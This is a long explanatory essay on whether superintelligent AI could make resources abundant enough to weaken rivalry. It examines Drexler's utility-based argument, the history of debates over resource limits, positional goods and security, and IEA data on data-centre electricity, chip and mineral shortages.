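# Could Superintelligent AI Expand the World's Resources Instead of Intensifying Competition for Them?

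## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Several heads of AI companies, and a smaller number of philosophers and engineers, expect AI to increase the supply of energy, materials and usable space so much that rivals would gain more from sharing the growth than from fighting over what exists now. The idea combines an old dispute about whether the Earth's resources limit human growth with a recent forecast that machines will do most research and, later, most physical work. Supporters usually call the outcome "abundance". Sceptics tend to ask who would own the new resources and what governments and companies might do to reach them first.

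Laid out in order, the claim has four steps:

1. AI takes over most scientific research, and robots under its control take over most physical labour.
2. This automated workforce multiplies the energy and materials that people can use, first on Earth and later in space.
3. With so much more to go round, rivals lose much of their reason to fight over shares.
4. The gains reach most people, including those who own none of the machines.

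Each step could fail even if the others succeed. AI could surpass every human chemist while robots still struggled with simple manual tasks, which would speed up research but not mining. Fully automated industry could be held back by a shortage of copper or a lack of planning permission. Governments could keep fighting over status or holy places however cheap electricity became. Even if the world had plenty of everything, a few thousand shareholders could own nearly all of it. Someone confident about each step should still be less confident about the whole, because if each of the four has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance that all succeed is only about 41 per cent. The steps also affect one another. A country that expects no share of the gains has a reason to fight before they arrive, so doubts about sharing also weaken the case for peace.

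*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how research and labour would turn into supply. It estimates that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, AI would account for most of the growth in total research effort, and the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. This research would also produce better robots, which would extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build the factories and power plants those robots need, until machines could build more machines without human labour. The paper calls the very fast growth in physical production that would follow an industrial explosion. It also lists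 factors that could slow progress, including slow experiments, such as drug trials and particle physics, and shortages of laboratory equipment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, so the same system could prepare a family's tax return and plan a railway bridge. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess software on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would outperform the best humans by a similar margin in law, chemistry and military planning too.

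Two children dividing the last pizza are in a zero-sum contest, because one child's gain is exactly the other's loss. A situation is positive-sum if all parties can gain at once, as when two neighbours lend each other a ladder and a drill. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, as when a bus passenger moves to an empty window seat. Growth makes Pareto improvements possible but does not guarantee them. If the total doubles while one party's share falls from a half to a fifth, that party has less than before.

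### The physical scale

Much of the claim's appeal comes from three numbers. A terawatt is a trillion watts, roughly the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors.

| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | about 20 | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 174,000 | about 8,700 |
| The Sun's total output (3.8 × 10^26 watts) | about 380 trillion | about 19 trillion |

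If human energy use rose a hundredfold, it would still equal little more than 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, before losses in the atmosphere and solar panels. The Earth receives under half a billionth of the Sun's output, which is why the argument so often extends to space. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the fraction as "two-billionths", presumably a slip for one part in two billion.)

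The resource base is the energy, materials, land and space that people can use with a given technology. It grows only when somebody builds the means to use more, such as a mine or a collector that turns a flow of energy into a supply. Geologists draw a similar line between reserves, the deposits that are profitable to extract today, and resources, which also include deposits that may become profitable later. The hope is that AI will provide technology that lets people use far more of these resources.

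### From Malthus to the bet

Thomas Malthus made the classic pessimistic case in 1798. He argued that population, left unchecked, multiplies by a constant factor each generation while the food supply grows only by constant additions, so hunger and disease must eventually limit population. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople, used a computer model of population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growth continued until resource depletion caused a collapse in the twenty-first century. When the modellers doubled the stock of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. This result matters for the AI argument because increasing the supply of one input may only make another the limit on growth.

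The economist Julian Simon argued that scarcity corrects itself, because a shortage raises the price and a high price rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, a more efficient process or a substitute. He called human ingenuity "the ultimate resource". The AI version of the argument uses the same reasoning, but with AI supplying the ingenuity. *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, a popular essay by Pueyo, traces every good back to land, raw materials, energy and human work, then argues that more intelligence can make each of them plentiful. By Pueyo's figures, a person had to work five hours to buy an hour of artificial light in 1800, and has to work less than a second today.

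In 1980 Simon bet on this view. He invited the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, to choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The stake was $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. All five prices fell, tin and tungsten by more than 60 per cent, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, the sum that Meadows, of *The Limits to Growth*, gives in her account of the bet.

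The 1980s were a favourable decade for Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, priced the same basket over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59 per cent. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won in the 1980s on an index of 42 commodities. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that wins split roughly evenly between Simon and Ehrlich.

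The bet's payout rule probably explains part of the gap between 61 per cent and an even split. A metal that doubled in price would have added $200 to Ehrlich's side, while one that halved would have taken away only $100. When prices swing widely but have no overall trend, this rule favours whoever bets on a rise.

The record since 1900 supports Simon more than the count of decades does. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and about 250 times as much nickel, at inflation-adjusted prices close to those of 1900. Prices are an imperfect gauge. A critic writing in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* points out that they reflect investors' beliefs and leave out environmental damage that nobody pays for. Still, a fortyfold rise in output at a steady price is hard to reconcile with a world running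 out of copper. The AI argument needs a good deal more than this, because abundance implies collapsing prices, and a century of human ingenuity kept metals about as expensive as before while demand soared.

### Space industry and the arrival of AI

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, agreed with the pessimists that the Earth had limits, but proposed to build elsewhere. In a 1974 article for *Physics Today*, and at more length in *The High Frontier* (1976), he described large rotating habitats made mostly from lunar rock. An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, called a mass driver, would throw the rock into space, which takes far less energy from the Moon than from the Earth. Workers in orbit would turn it into living space and into solar power stations that beamed energy to Earth. O'Neill thought that most industry could leave the Earth within about a century. He also connected his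 plan to war, arguing that states had fought over land that nobody could extend and that habitats would add land. The plan depended on thousands of people living and working in orbit, and on launch prices far lower than the Space Shuttle ever achieved. Capable robots would remove the need for so many people in orbit, which is why O'Neill's plan has been revived in discussions of AI.

Eric Drexler, who worked on O'Neill's space-settlement studies as a student in the 1970s, later supplied the incentive argument that most current versions of the claim use. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that when the total may grow a thousandfold, securing a fair share matters far more than getting a larger one, and fighting puts the fair share at risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already linked superintelligence and space in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "cosmic endowment" for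 the matter and energy that a mature civilisation could reach among the stars. He urges rival AI projects to collaborate early, partly because a small share of this endowment would satisfy most human wishes many times over.

### What AI companies' leaders say now

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has stated nearly the whole chain in public. (He ran the company until August 2026, when, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), he became its chair and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet.) In Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he says that if AI helps to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy would cost "basically zero". Cheap energy would make desalination cheap, ending water shortages. It would also make rocket fuel cheap, because electricity can split seawater into hydrogen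 and oxygen. Cheap rocket fuel would make asteroid mining feasible, although the infrastructure would take decades. At that point, Hassabis says, the world would no longer be in a zero-sum game, "at least from a resource perspective".

Perrigo objected that somebody would still grow rich from the asteroids and that land is finite. Hassabis granted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it, and he said he had not spent much time on how the wealth would spread. He expects technology to solve climate change because he doubts that countries will act together quickly enough, yet a fair division of the gains from AI would also require countries to act together, and he does not resolve this tension. In February 2026 he repeated the forecast of "radical abundance" to Fortune, with a horizon of 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning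 AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). By June he was telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy will both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots mine and refine minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. He thinks sharing superintelligence widely will take deliberate effort. Once developers have made it safe, he says, they should make it cheap and keep it from being concentrated in any one person, company or country.

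All these men run, or help to run, companies that gain from the forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledges this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he writes that AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists". He still calls the upside of AI more radical than most people think. But he also complains of an "excessively 'sci-fi' tone" in such discussions and gives space exploration as an example, so the leaders of the field do not all accept the same chain of reasoning.

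Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, goes furthest. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" for everyone (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). That February, when he announced the merger of SpaceX with his AI company xAI, he described how it might begin, with data centres in orbit paying for "self-growing bases on the Moon" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Business Chief's *Inside Elon Musk's Strategic SpaceX-xAI Merger*, lunar factories and a mass driver like O'Neill's could then put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power".

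A thousand terawatts is fifty times what humanity uses now. One per cent of the Sun's output is 3.8 trillion terawatts. Factories adding a thousand terawatts a year would take 3.8 billion years to reach that, but if the amount they added doubled every year, they would take about 32 years.

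## Why would a larger supply of resources weaken the motive to fight?

Eric Drexler argues that when total resources could grow a thousandfold, getting a fair share matters more than getting a larger one. His argument depends on how much extra resources are worth to someone who already has plenty. He first presented it in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and wrote it up six years later in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" is Drexler's term for an outcome that is very nearly a Pareto improvement on today's world.

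The model has two parties, A and B, which could be companies or great powers. Each starts with half of all resources, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. Drexler considers three futures, in which the total stays at 1, rises to 1.5, or rises to 1,000. In each, A can settle for half or try to take 90 per cent. Drexler draws these cases as curves, but they are easier to check as numbers.

| Total | Even split, each | A's holding if A takes 90% | B's holding if A takes 90% |
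|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 100 |

When the total stays at 1, the contest over resources is zero-sum. Utility is the value that holders get from resources, as opposed to the amount they hold. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling adds the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If A raises its share from 50 to 90 per cent, A gains ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and B loses ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, so the seizure does more harm than good overall. But A does not bear B's loss, so the two still want opposite things.

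A total of 1.5 leaves room for both to gain. This is a large increase by ordinary standards, since it would take about twelve years at the 3.5 per cent a year that Drexler gives as typical of world growth. Yet B still has a lot to fear, because if A takes 90 per cent of the total, B is left with 0.15, less than a third of its original 0.5. B would do better if A took only the growth, because B would then keep the full 0.5.

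When the total reaches 1,000, the order of these two greedy strategies reverses. If A takes all the growth, B still has 0.5, but if A takes 90 per cent of the total, B has 100, which is 200 times its starting point. A very lopsided division would now make both parties rich. Drexler concludes that B has less reason to resist and that A has less reason to be greedy. The first conclusion follows if B cares only about how much it has, but the second requires an assumption beyond logarithmic utility.

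### What the logarithm leaves unchanged

Taking 90 per cent of a total Q instead of half is worth an extra ln(0.9Q) − ln(0.5Q). Q cancels, leaving ln(1.8), or about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. A larger total therefore leaves the temptation to grab unchanged but increases the benefit of sharing. If an even split gives A 1.5, A gains 0.41 over its starting position of 1, which is less than the extra 0.59 from grabbing. If an even split gives A 1,000, the gain is 6.91, nearly twelve times that extra 0.59.

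Drexler concedes the point in a footnote to the 2024 article. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who, in one scenario, either stays at that level or rises to $200,000, and in another rises to either $100 million or $200 million. The two doublings are equal on a logarithmic scale, yet most people would care far more about the first. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they judge it. He adds that his argument requires leaders to face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion. His 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, repeats this condition.

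The result depends heavily on whether A decides once or reconsiders as resources grow. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and if A reconsiders at each one, it compares a peaceful gain of 0.69 with the same extra 0.59 every time. Governments usually decide this way, one budget or term of office at a time. A single decision would fit best if the expansion came within a few years and everyone expected it.

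A more sharply curved utility function would shrink the temptation without appealing to perspective. Suppose a party's utility is u = −1/c, where c is its holding. As c grows, u rises towards zero but never reaches it, so there is a limit to how well off anyone can be. Taking 90 per cent instead of half then raises a party's utility by 0.89 when the total is 1, by 0.59 when it is 1.5, and by less than 0.001 when it is 1,000. An even split of a total of 1,000 would already give A 99.9 per cent of all the value it could ever gain.

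The two explanations of the $100,000 example lead to different predictions. If utility curves like −1/c, a party that has become enormously rich stays uninterested in taking the rest. If the party was indifferent only because it was judging larger sums from a starting point of $100,000, its indifference may fade once $100 million feels normal, and the next doubling may look as attractive as the first did. A bargain the parties made before the growth would then have to hold even after they began to want more.

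Economists measure the curve with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/c. The temptation shrinks as the total grows if the coefficient is above 1. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for selective publication, they found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Drexler's second conclusion fails at the economics mean but holds throughout the finance range. The estimates come from consumption data within the ordinary range of incomes, so they are weak evidence about how a government would value a thousandfold gain.

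Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows that the answer to a related problem depends heavily on this number. He asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual chance of killing everyone (both figures are illustrative). With logarithmic utility, it should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent.

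The curvature that makes seizing the surplus unattractive also makes most of the surplus hardly worth having, which is awkward for the argument from abundance. Under the utility function −1/c, an even split of a tenfold expansion delivers 90 per cent of all possible value. Rivals with such preferences would have little reason to fight over the remaining hundredfold or to take risks to create it.

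Drexler adds that some desires can be satisfied completely, which would make extra resources lose value faster still. That is plainly true of food but seems less true of money in general. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the Wharton business school, compared more than 33,000 working Americans with two groups of wealthy people, numbering 49 and 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale was just above 4 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. Killingsworth does not claim to have proved that money causes the difference, but if there is a point at which people have enough money, these millionaires do not seem to have reached it.

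### The odds a grab would need

The logarithm does support a different claim, about risk. A party that reaches for nearly everything provokes opposition and may lose, or as Drexler put it in his talk, "greed brings risk". Suppose that A's attempt either succeeds, which gives it 90 per cent of the total, or fails, which returns it to 0.5. Measured from the starting point, an even split is worth ln(Q) and a successful grab is worth ln(1.8Q). If p is the chance of success, grabbing pays only when

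p × ln(1.8Q) > ln(Q).

For a total of 1.5, p must exceed 0.41/0.99, or about 41 per cent. For a total of 1,000, it must exceed 6.91/7.50, or about 92 per cent. The same calculation for other utility functions gives the following thresholds.

| Total | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any chance | any chance | any chance |
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 53% | 80% | 95% |
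| 1,000 | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |

The top row reads "any chance" because A would gain nothing from an even split of a fixed total and, on these assumptions, would lose nothing if it failed.

The rise from 41 to 92 per cent is the soundest part of Drexler's case. It requires only that A would rather not risk a very large certain gain for a somewhat larger uncertain one, and nobody has to be generous or lose interest in wealth. Beyond a total of 1,000, however, the logarithmic threshold rises slowly, and a sufficiently confident aggressor would still attack however large the total. Deterring a party that puts its chances of winning at 95 per cent would take a total of about 70,000, and at 99 per cent the total would have to exceed 10^25.

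In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that nobody can justifiably be very confident of winning an AI race, since rivals may have secret capabilities and intelligence reports may be wrong. This is a reasonable view of the evidence a leader would have, but it is only partly reassuring, because leaders can feel certain without justification.

The calculation also assumes that the loser forfeits the growth but keeps everything it had before. If failure instead left A with a tenth of its present holding, the threshold would be 82 per cent for a total of 1.5 and 94 per cent for a total of 1,000. Most of the deterrence would then come from the danger of war, and abundance would add little. If the victor let the loser keep 10 per cent of the new total, the threshold would be about 73 per cent at every total, because the loser's holding would grow in step with the winner's. A thousandfold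 expansion therefore restrains A only if A would get none of it after a failed attempt to take everything.

The other assumption is that peace gives A half the total for certain. If A expected only 1 per cent of the thousandfold total, that would still be twenty times its present wealth. Yet A would gain from fighting once its odds of winning reached 40 per cent, almost the same threshold as when the total is 1.5. If A expected half but saw a one-in-five chance that the peace would collapse and leave it with 0.5, it would fight at odds of 74 per cent. A's restraint therefore depends on what it expects from a peaceful division, which in turn depends on whether rivals can agree on one and keep to it.

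Doubt about the expansion has a similar effect. If A sees only a one-in-ten chance of the thousandfold total, and otherwise expects no growth, its threshold falls to 54 per cent. This is why Drexler insists that leaders must understand the prospect in advance. In 2018 he complained that officials could not seriously discuss such possibilities, and he proposed that analysts draft cooperative policies for when events made discussion possible. Several heads of AI companies have since begun to forecast abundance in public, which could restrain a government that believes them and expects a share.

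### People who value every unit equally

The linear column in the table describes people for whom each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Some may be greedy, but the clearest cases are moral. Somebody who wants to bring as many happy lives as possible into existence would find the billionth star as useful as the first. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses people like this, whose impartial values "scale more linearly with resources". For them, the gain from taking a larger share grows in proportion to the total. Taking 90 per cent instead of half is worth 0.4 units today and would be worth 400 after a thousandfold expansion. The chance of winning they need never rises above five in nine, so a modest advantage is enough to make them gamble however much there is to share.

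Few people have purely linear values, but even a small linear concern may matter, because it grows while the other motives level off. Once people have all the houses and holidays they want, they have reason to seek more resources only for aims that have no limit. Suppose A has the usual logarithmic utility plus 0.01 for every unit it holds. Today the addition increases the temptation to take 90 per cent by less than 1 per cent, too little to notice in A's behaviour. With a total of 1,000, it lowers the threshold for a grab from 92 to about 72 per cent.

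Nobody knows how common such aims will be. The main worked example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* assumes that people value goods linearly, but Forethought also says it is "massively uncertain" about the structure of people's preferences in the long run. The model also includes only humans. AI systems with their own aims could also claim resources, and their utility functions may not have the same shape as a person's.

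### Goods that growth cannot multiply

*Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 article by Drexler, later assigned illustrative payoffs to great powers' choice between cooperation and domination. Each side scores 95 if both cooperate, while a successful bid for domination scores 100 for the winner and −100 for the loser. A power would therefore need more than a 97.5 per cent chance of winning for domination to be the better bet. The 95 is an assumption, and Drexler admits in a footnote that it is based on material welfare and "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

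These are examples of what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Most writers now use the term for things people value for how their holding ranks against others', such as status, but Hirsch used it more broadly. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality. Nature and history limit the supply of some, such as fine landscapes and Old Master paintings. Others lose their value as more people have them. A status symbol no longer signals status when everyone has one, and an undiscovered beach loses its appeal once enough people find it. Leadership jobs are also positional goods, since a country with a thousand presidents could not give each of them what a president has now.

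As Tyssedal points out, people would compete for many of these goods even if nobody cared about status. Coastal land, for example, is worth having for the swimming, but the supply is limited, so it goes to the highest bidder.

Hirsch thought that growth would make such contests worse. People who lack food and shelter mostly want things an economy can produce more of. Once they have those, they want a house in a suburb with a view of open country, or a senior job, but everyone else has become richer too, so house prices rise and applicants spend more years in education to get the same jobs. Growth had kept the peace by giving everyone more, but it could no longer do so in the positional economy. Hirsch feared that this would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", meaning that a struggle of all against all would replace the mutual benefit of Adam Smith's markets. *The Neglected Realm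 of Social Scarcity* summarizes Hirsch as concluding that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

If A cared only about its share of the total, an even split of 1,000 would be worth no more to it than an even split of 1, and the threshold for a grab would fall back to "any chance". But if A gives equal weight to the amount it holds and to its share, both on a logarithmic scale, and a failed grab costs both sides the growth, A still needs odds of about 85 per cent when the total is 1,000. The threshold drops to 54 per cent only when its share makes up nine-tenths of what A cares about. Drexler's argument therefore holds if A has an ordinary desire for status, but not if that desire overrides its other aims. A government that cannot accept being second, or that wants a particular holy city, may be in that position.

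Drexler replies that growth lets people keep their ranks while everyone's living standards rise. In the talk he imagined billionaires who "remain on top, and build starships" while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. This should reassure people who want to keep their position, but it offers nothing to those who want to move up, because a rising power can take first place only if someone else gives it up.

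He also expects people to care more about non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, such as software, music or the recipe for a vaccine. AI will surely produce many of these, but people sometimes compete even over goods that are easy to copy. Donald Hirsch, Fred's son, writes in a reflection in *Note Biografiche* that anyone can now send information around the world at no extra cost, yet where knowledge is power it can be "the ultimate positional good". His example is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put its course materials online for free while stressing that they were not the same as an MIT education. Similarly, a state's best code-breaking method could be copied at no cost, but it is valuable to that state mainly because its rivals do not have it.

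### Power and security

Drexler finds power over others the hardest positional motive to answer, and he calls it "problematic" even in a world of plenty. Two parties cannot each command the other, even if output rises a thousandfold. Whoever holds such power can also revise the division of resources later, so even a party that doesn't want to dominate others has reason to fear a rival that might gain that power.

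Fear of this kind undermines the conclusion that B can tolerate a small share. If military strength follows resources, a split of 90 to 10 gives A nine times B's strength, whatever the total. B could be 200 times richer than today and still be unable to defend itself against A. A might also try for 90 per cent just to stop B from getting it first, without wanting to spend any of it.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", but he denies that safety must depend on relative wealth. He argues that the threat to a country comes from a rival using its resources to attack, and that good enough defences could make an attack pointless even for a much richer rival. He calls this condition defensive stability.

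*Coercive Cooperation* draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 about the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which then arms in response. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The paper proposes that AI could improve both conditions. Automated industry would build defensive systems in huge numbers, with limits on what they could do, and AI-assisted inspection would let each side confirm those limits without learning the other's legitimate secrets.

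Jervis's framework describes the conditions under which rivals could relax, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will bring them about, and Drexler offers little support for that step. He calls it a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one after its release, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. Drexler acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could lead to a dystopia. It would also require each power to let a monitoring system into its own laboratories, and powers that could agree to that would already have overcome much of their distrust.

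Defences can be dangerous, because a country that can block retaliation can attack more safely. As Forethought notes, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for this reason, to keep both sides vulnerable. A move to defensive stability would have to make both sides safe at roughly the same pace. If country A finished its shield a year before country B, B would spend that year exposed to a rival that no longer feared a counter-attack, so B would have a reason to strike before A's shield was ready.

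## Is AI easing resource shortages now, or adding to them?

So far AI has added to shortages more than it has relieved them, although the amounts are small globally. Data centres use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, but their builders want turbines, transformers and memory chips faster than factories can make them. AI could save more energy than data centres consume, but most of that saving is still a forecast. Fusion power and new materials, on which much of the hope for abundance depends, are further off.

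### Electricity and equipment

The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and its central forecast for 2030 is 945 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent. They drew an average of 55 gigawatts over the year, or about 0.3 per cent of humanity's total energy use of 20 terawatts. These figures include data centres that mostly store email and stream films. The IEA expects data centres built for AI to use about half of all data-centre electricity by 2030.

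Data centres should cause slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, but their effect varies by region. American electricity use will rise by more than 420 TWh over five years, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. American data centres should add about 200 TWh, nearly half of that. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of these projects, but the grid operator must study each one before approving a connection.

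A new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, a gas turbine around five years and a transformer two to three. Memory chips have become scarce too, because AI servers need a fast type that uses three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. More capable AI could shorten some of these waits, for instance by doing grid operators' studies. It would do less to shorten the two years needed to bring a new chip factory into operation, at least until robots can do much of the building.

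Copper is under less strain. The IEA expects data-centre capacity to grow by 112 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a figure often quoted in the industry, that would take about 3 million tonnes, or under 3 per cent of mine output over that period. Data centres' water use is also modest nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, which is less than the country withdraws from its rivers, lakes, aquifers and coasts in two hours. But water shortages are local, and one large site can make a dry county's shortage much worse.

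Whether data centres raise household bills depends on the local grid. Power stations and cables cost almost as much to own when idle as when busy, so a steady new customer on a grid with spare capacity spreads the cost over more units of electricity and can lower everyone's price. On a tight grid, the same customer forces the utility to build more capacity, and prices may rise. The IEA thinks data centres are likely to require new investment wherever they cluster, and they can be built faster than power stations and grids. Regulators have to decide who pays. Virginia's regulators have approved a separate tariff for very large customers from January 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres about twice what large customers pay now.

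Julian Simon would have expected the shortages to attract new supply, and there are signs that they have. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power that year, and their agreements to buy from small modular reactors (nuclear plants built largely from factory-made parts) grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts. The first of those reactors should start up around 2030. An IEA study of share prices found that investors expected AI to help turbine makers and some nuclear companies, but not the energy sector as a whole.

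### How states compete for the inputs

Shortages can temporarily make some of AI's inputs zero-sum. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory factories can supply enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, so servers that go to one country are unavailable to others.

Governments were competing over such inputs before memory ran short. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in efficient power electronics, and refines most of its rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare-earth elements.

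The chip controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. The IEA reports that these developers lack high-end chips and that China's own chips use far more energy for the same work, so they have focused on training and running models with less computation. They also tend to release their models for anyone to download, and in 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads from open-source platforms.

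The 2026 conflict in the Middle East also exposed chipmakers' dependence on helium from the Gulf. They use helium to cool their equipment and have no substitute for it in making the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until strikes damaged its plants, and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz then held up shipments. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had been buying more than half their helium from the Gulf. Chipmakers have kept production going with stockpiles and other suppliers, but the price of helium has risen sharply. Combatants have also attacked data centres.

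Drexler's argument is about rivals who expect a thousandfold expansion, and these governments may not expect one. Their behaviour is still discouraging, because the contest over inputs comes before any abundance. A state that did expect it might even guard its gallium or chips more closely, if it thought they would decide who achieved the expansion first.

### How much energy could AI save?

In Chile, an AI forecasting model up to 15 per cent more accurate than earlier ones lets the grid use more wind power. In eight European countries, software adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 gigawatts when supply is tight. The IEA estimates that adopting existing AI tools like these throughout industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about as much energy as Indonesia uses, or 3 per cent of global final energy consumption.

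The estimate extrapolates from well-documented cases to whole sectors, and the IEA says most successes so far have been individual projects. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Another obstacle is that in many countries a regulated utility earns a return on the capital it invests, so it makes more money by building a substation than by buying software that makes the substation unnecessary.

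Despite these savings, AI could also increase demand in two ways. Data centres use electricity, and faster economic growth lets people buy more of everything, including energy.

| Effect on world energy demand in 2035 | Exajoules a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | 3.4 to 5.9 | Server shipments and planned projects |
| Extra economic growth due to AI | 6 to 19 | Models of productivity and trade |
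| Savings from existing AI tools | up to −13.5 | Case studies scaled up to whole sectors |

Adding the rows gives a range from a fall of about 4 exajoules to a rise of about 25, depending on how much of the saving happens. The IEA declines to give a net figure because it trusts the first row far more than the other two. Even the extremes are small compared with the roughly 450 exajoules that final users consume today, and nothing in the table comes close to a hundredfold increase in supply.

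But the IEA did not try to model superintelligence. Its growth figures assume that AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8 per cent larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The same report mentions a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which artificial general intelligence leads to growth of 18 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy would grow to about five times its original size in a decade, and the IEA's energy forecasts would no longer apply.

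### The rebound effect

Efficiency gains often save less than engineers expect, because they make a service cheaper and people then use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel needed to deliver a parcel by 20 per cent. If cheaper delivery leads customers to order 10 per cent more parcels, fuel use falls by only 12 per cent (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), and two-fifths of the saving is lost. If they order over 25 per cent more, fuel use rises. William Stanley Jevons described this stronger case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

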